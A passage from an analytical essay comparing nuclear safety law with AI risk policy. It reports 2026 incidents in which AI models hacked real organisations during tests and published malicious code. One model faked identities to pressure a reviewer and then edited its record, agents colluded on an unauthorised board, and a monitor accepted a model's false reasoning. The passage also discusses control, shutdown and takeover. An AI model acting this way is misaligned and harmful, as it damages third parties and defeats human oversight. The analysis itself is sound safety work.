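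The Kalkar court also required the probability of harm to be lower the graver the possible harm. SB 53 sets a minimum amount of harm, but above that minimum it applies the same test however large the harm. A danger to 51 people and a danger to everyone alive must both be "foreseeable and material". A court could read "material" more broadly for the larger danger, and the legislature's introductory findings mention care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, but the definition does not require that broader reading. OpenAI's criteria had the same gap, because they required a measurement however great the possible harm.

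The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes how severity leads to stricter controls for uses such as AI in critical infrastructure. The code requires companies to assess its four gravest risks however unlikely they are. When a company later decides whether a risk is acceptable, the code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but lets the company decide how much larger that margin should be for a catastrophe.

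The AI rules are more specific about the duty to reconsider than the Kalkar ruling, which set parliament no deadline. Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life. Signatories of the EU code must reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or earlier if a serious incident, a near miss or a change in a model's abilities gives them reason to. California and New York also require a yearly review. But a company can weaken its framework after a review, and the two state laws then require it only to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

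Reviewing a company's framework does not change the legal definition of the dangers it must cover. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York, the supervising office will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including that definition.

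## What do these disasters teach about dismissing AI failure modes?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests. The testers had not prepared for this because they thought the models could not reach real systems. The incidents did far less damage than a reactor meltdown, but they show how people who build and test AI come to leave a scenario out of their plans.

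### The companies that were supposed to be fictional

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find hidden data on the network of an invented company. The testers switch off the filters that normally stop the model from hacking so they can measure its full ability. This is safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers.

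In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Each case involved a different model, and the earliest was in January. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that the two organisations the company had managed to reach by late July had not noticed anything.

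Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, and that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular had also supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests.

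All these tests relied on the assumption that the models were offline. If that was true, any company the models attacked had to be fictional. Anthropic wrote in July that a test with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, since nothing in it is real. Nobody seems to have estimated how likely an open connection was. As at Chernobyl and in the Gulf of Mexico, people trusted a safeguard they had not checked under the conditions that mattered. Checking it would have taken little effort, and Anthropic lists a proper test of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

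The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made a different mistake. It deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

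People disagreed about whether to blame the tests or the models. The security specialist McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic's disclosure, like an earlier one by OpenAI, described mainly a failure of containment that familiar security practice could have prevented. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It retracted this in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

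McKerchar is right, and Anthropic agrees, that a closed connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have changed what the model was inclined to do. The testers would have gone on believing that the model would behave well if it ever got out. The relief valve failure at Three Mile Island was also an ordinary fault that revealed a more general problem, in how operators read their instruments. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Companies do profit from seeming powerful, but AISI sells no models, and its account was among the most embarrassing.

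### Behaviour that researchers had only predicted

For years, researchers had argued that an AI system might deceive people simply because deception helped it finish a task. AISI writes that such deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. In the most serious case AISI describes, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

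Cooperation between AI systems has moved from theory to observation even faster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) still described collusion between systems as a hypothesis. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. In AISI's test, too, one agent left public offers of collaboration, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. The agents in these tests only helped each other to attack, whereas Dung and Mai were concerned about a model that covers up for another model it is supposed to monitor.

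These observations show that models can do such things, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often they do. The testers had switched off the usual filters, the tasks were very hard, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic later built a simulation of its worst incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic warns against taking these figures as rates for ordinary use, because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The figures are also hard to interpret because, in every harmful run, the model had written in its reasoning, this time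 correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October 2026 alongside an investigation by AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models did better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models noticed they were being tested. It is therefore hard to say whether the newer models are safer.

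Other tests have been reassuring. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models never pursued an aim of their own or tried to hide what they had done. No test has shown a model taking power or keeping it against people trying to take it back.

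### Write down the reason, and what would overturn it

People who leave a scenario out of a plan should record why, because the reason determines when they have to reconsider the decision. If AISI's file had said that internet access was acceptable because current models do not approach strangers, anyone preparing to test a much more capable model would have seen that the reason might no longer hold. If the file had merely called internet access standard practice, nobody would have had a reason to reopen the question. A written reason can also expose a misunderstanding. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If each had written down who was responsible for keeping the models offline, they might have noticed.

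The record should also name in advance the evidence that would bring the scenario back into the plan. TEPCO's managers could keep waiting for better advice about the 15.7-metre wave because nobody had decided beforehand what finding would oblige them to act. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry for this purpose. An authority would keep a list of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would each file the signal that would make them act, their planned response and the resources they had set aside. They might also have to deposit money, which they would lose if the signal came and they did nothing. In one of the scenarios, a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

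A promise of this kind is of little use if a company can keep it with a vague word. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic rated misalignment risk in high-stakes settings as low, one step higher than before. Outsiders can judge such a change only if they know which observations separate "very low" from "low".

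In AI testing, a bad result should count for more than a good one. If a model deceives a stranger in a test, it clearly can do so and sometimes will. If a newer model does not, it may have improved, or it may have recognised the test. Engineers have less of this problem with pumps, which do not behave differently when inspected. A single bad result from an AI test can justify bringing a scenario back into the plan, but a good result is a weaker reason for taking it out.

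### Safeguards that share a weakness

The flood at Fukushima disabled generators, pumps and switchboards together, and AI safeguards can also fail together. Anthropic uses another AI model to review its models' actions and flag dangerous ones. When its researchers ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Because the monitor had repeated the model's mistake, it added almost no protection in this incident. Anthropic says that its newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

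A whole industry can share a weakness too. Anthropic, Meta and Google compete and train their models separately, but all three used the same testing company and were affected by the same fault in its environment. Before July 2026 they had clean records because nobody had been looking for incidents, but a regulator might have taken those records as independent evidence that such tests were safe. When Anthropic started a review, it found its first three incidents within two days, and the earliest was about three months old.

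### Who judges the tests?

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 shows why whoever judges whether a danger can be dismissed should not also bear the burden of guarding against it. The company trained two versions, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these exercises and penalised it for unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

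The decision was not reckless given the evidence Anthropic had, since the exercises were new and seemed to make the model lazy. An outside judge might have made the same choice, but would have gained nothing from a more popular product and might have asked for another test before dismissing a small difference in safety.

Outside review of AI companies has begun, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, which was written for METR and based only on the company's own report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reader cannot tell from a published review how many critical ones a company would have blocked. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi,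 2026) reports that METR has since obtained much wider access, with its researchers able to use internal systems as employees do, and notes that this also raises questions about independence. Reviewers need enough access to find what the company has missed and the freedom to publish it.

Independent judges can still be wrong, as AISI was about its own test. Nuclear regulators who were not paid by the industry have also been wrong. Outside judges are useful mainly because they have different interests, and sometimes because they have different blind spots.

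### Preparing without knowing the cause

AISI had no monitor that looked for deceptive agents. Its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, as they might have noticed any intruder, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A human reviewer protected the software project by refusing the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it only in a secure environment. None of these precautions required anyone to predict the scenario. Similarly, American nuclear plants now keep portable pumps for a loss of power from any cause.

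In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) recommend protecting language models with methods that work without probabilities, such as safety margins, several different filters, a safe state to which a system returns when something goes wrong, and gradual release. A probabilistic risk assessment requires a complete list of accidents. Nobody has one for language models, and it is even harder to compile when an intelligent opponent is looking for gaps. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than a hundred strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. When engineers applied the catalogue to a system that used a language model to answer questions, they judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That figure does not measure how much safer the system became.

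Preparation of this kind has limits. AISI's agent had been active since 25 July, and the alarm came on the 28th. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Detecting an intruder after three days is good enough if the damage is a few false accounts, but it would be too late for a system that could make itself impossible to stop within a day.

### Where a model is unlike a reactor

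Nuclear engineers have more than 20,000 reactor-years of experience, which is still too little to confirm their lowest risk estimates. AI developers have many more runs but understand them less well. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Both figures are correct for their settings. The first covers many models and tests, most of which gave the model little opportunity to attack anything real, while the second covers one aggressive model with a very hard task and an open connection. The rate would be different again in another setting, and nobody knows which setting resembles the way people will use next year's models.

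The record also goes out of date quickly. A reactor built in 1975 was much the same machine in 1985, so ten years without an accident gave engineers some evidence about the eleventh. An AI developer may replace a model after a few months with one that has new abilities. AISI's decision about internet access was probably sound when it was made, but it became unsound even though nobody changed the test. Change can also improve safety, as it may have done with the models that followed Mythos 5. Either way, a safety judgement about AI needs to be reviewed much sooner than one about a sea wall. Mengesha points out that there may be no time to learn from accidents as the nuclear industry did.

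Engineers can usually find a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as the air-cooled generator at Fukushima. Alignment methods are harder to diversify. Dung and Mai compare seven real or proposed methods against seven general conditions under which a method might fail.

Three of the cheapest safety methods could fail in nearly the same ways. In one, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like. In another, a second AI does the rating, and in the third, a weaker system supervises the training of a stronger one. All three may fail if the model only pretends to share its trainers' aims, if its abilities jump suddenly, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. More unusual methods share fewer of these weaknesses, but some would be expensive or produce less capable models, so companies have little reason to adopt them. This comparison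 is exploratory and rests on argument, not experiments. Even so, three such methods probably don't give a company three independent layers of defence.

An AI model also has no fixed site, so officials can't prepare for an accident the way they can with a reactor, by drawing a zone around it, keeping iodine tablets there and planning evacuation routes.

The people AISI's agents approached could have been anywhere, and they had no reason to expect a British government test in their inbox. Emergency planning for AI therefore has to protect many possible targets instead of one neighbourhood.

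The missing site is an advantage in one respect. The crew at Fukushima could not simply switch the danger off, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. AISI took less than an hour to switch off the danger it faced. An AI model can be reliably shut down like this only while the people in charge control every computer it runs on. Once copies exist elsewhere, they may have no way to stop it.

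Terrorism is perhaps a better nuclear comparison for AI failures than flooding, because a model's behaviour may depend on whether it takes its surroundings for a test, whereas TEPCO's beliefs had no effect on the tsunami off Fukushima. The German court in the Brunsbüttel case noted that attacks depend on people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Planners also assume that an attacker will look for whatever the plan left out. It is not clear that AI models do this deliberately, but a model that keeps searching for a way to finish an impossible task may still find such a gap.

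### Is an AI takeover too speculative to guide policy?

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who take this view think an AI takeover requires a long chain of unproven steps, and that planning for it diverts attention and money from harms AI already causes. Laws written for an imaginary disaster may also do damage, such as by keeping useful tools from people who need them.

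The incidents of 2026 have weakened part of this argument, because it is no longer speculative that a model may deceive strangers or enter systems without permission. But a sceptic can accept this and still doubt the rest of the chain. The agent that tried to smuggle code into a software project failed because one person looked at the code. For people to lose control permanently, a model would have to overcome very many such people, along with banks, armies and other AI systems working for the defence. The incidents show that models can take the early steps but provide little evidence about whether they can take the last ones, so someone who wants costly measures against a takeover needs a separate argument.

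Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object less to the scenario than to attempts to estimate its probability. In a 2024 essay on existential risk from AI, they argued that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction by AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among forecasters with outstanding records was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a government should restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

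*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience instead, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from harm whichever forecast proves right, such as stronger computer security and better incident reporting. It opposes attempts to confine powerful models to a few companies, partly because doing so creates single points of failure. The trouble with Irregular's test environment supports this argument, since one contractor's mistake affected three developers.

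Their criticism of the numbers is at least as strong as Downer and Ramana's criticism of reactor estimates, because reactor analysts can at least test the parts. But resilience does not remove the need to judge likelihood. A government can afford to check its networks whatever the chance of a takeover, but delaying a new generation of models by a year would cost a great deal, and nobody can decide whether the delay is worthwhile without at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is. Resilience also assumes that somebody is left in a position to recover, so it suits a blackout much better than a permanent loss of control. Mengesha adds that companies will supply too little resilience if left alone, because each pays for its own precautions while everybody benefits.

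Others hold that a large enough possible harm demands action even if its probability is very low. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, then lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸), a reduction too small to measure, saves at least 100 million lives in expectation.

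This arithmetic would give nearly the same weight to any made-up story about the end of the world, a problem the German court recognised in the collider case. A more modest version avoids the problem by counting only people alive today. With about eight billion people, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Few governments would ignore a danger of that size. The argument then depends on whether one in 10,000 is a reasonable figure and whether a proposed measure would lower it. The observed behaviour of models is some reason to take the danger seriously, which the made-up stories lack, but it does not establish the probability.

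### The collider test applied to AI

The Federal Constitutional Court's 2010 order on the Large Hadron Collider provides a test for enormous harms that does not require such figures. The test is whether scientists can practically exclude the harm, and whether anybody has given a comprehensible account of how it might happen. The court has not applied this test to AI, and the application that follows is the author's own, not an established legal view.

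Someone bringing a complaint about AI would have a stronger case than the collider complainant, who had no coherent account of the danger. Scientists have published detailed accounts of how people might lose control of AI systems, and other scientists have criticised them. Several of the early steps in these accounts have occurred in tests, but the later steps remain conjecture. A court could still call the whole chain hypothetical, but it would have to explain why the respectable scientists who disagree do not raise reasonable doubt. The complainant would also have to answer the sceptics' best argument, that intelligence alone does not give a machine power over everyone else.

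In the lawsuit over CERN's collider, the government denied that there was any hazard, and the court thought this mattered. AI developers have not made the same denial. When Bowman and colleagues called the risk of contributing to a catastrophe very low but "not fully negligible", they conceded that there was a hazard, which the collider complainant had been unable to show. The concession is limited, because a catastrophe in their sense need not be the end of humanity. It would also be a pity if honesty put a company at a legal disadvantage against a competitor that published nothing.

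Whether anyone can practically exclude an apocalyptic outcome depends on the model. For the models of 2026, a developer can point to what the models failed to do and how quickly AISI stopped them. For much more capable models, there is no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays in the collider's safety case, because no advanced AI system occurs in nature. The nearest substitute is experience with the previous model, but it helps only if the next model is similar in the respects that matter, and developers are trying to change those respects.

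A German government that helped build such a model would therefore have difficulty justifying it under the strict part of the order. A complaint about a private company, particularly a foreign one, would be much less likely to succeed, because the state then has only a duty to protect its citizens, with wide discretion about how to do so. Judges would not replace the state's scientific assessment with their own. They might object if the government had assessed advanced AI but left out loss of control altogether, because the Schleswig judges annulled the Brunsbüttel licence for that kind of omission.

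The order also leaves open what counts as the project. CERN had one machine, with a planned number of collisions. AI developers release one model after another, each only somewhat more capable than the last, and someone may be able to defend each release by arguing that the previous model caused no catastrophe. If a court examined only the newest model, it might approve every step towards a system it would have refused at the start. German reactor licensing had a similar weakness.
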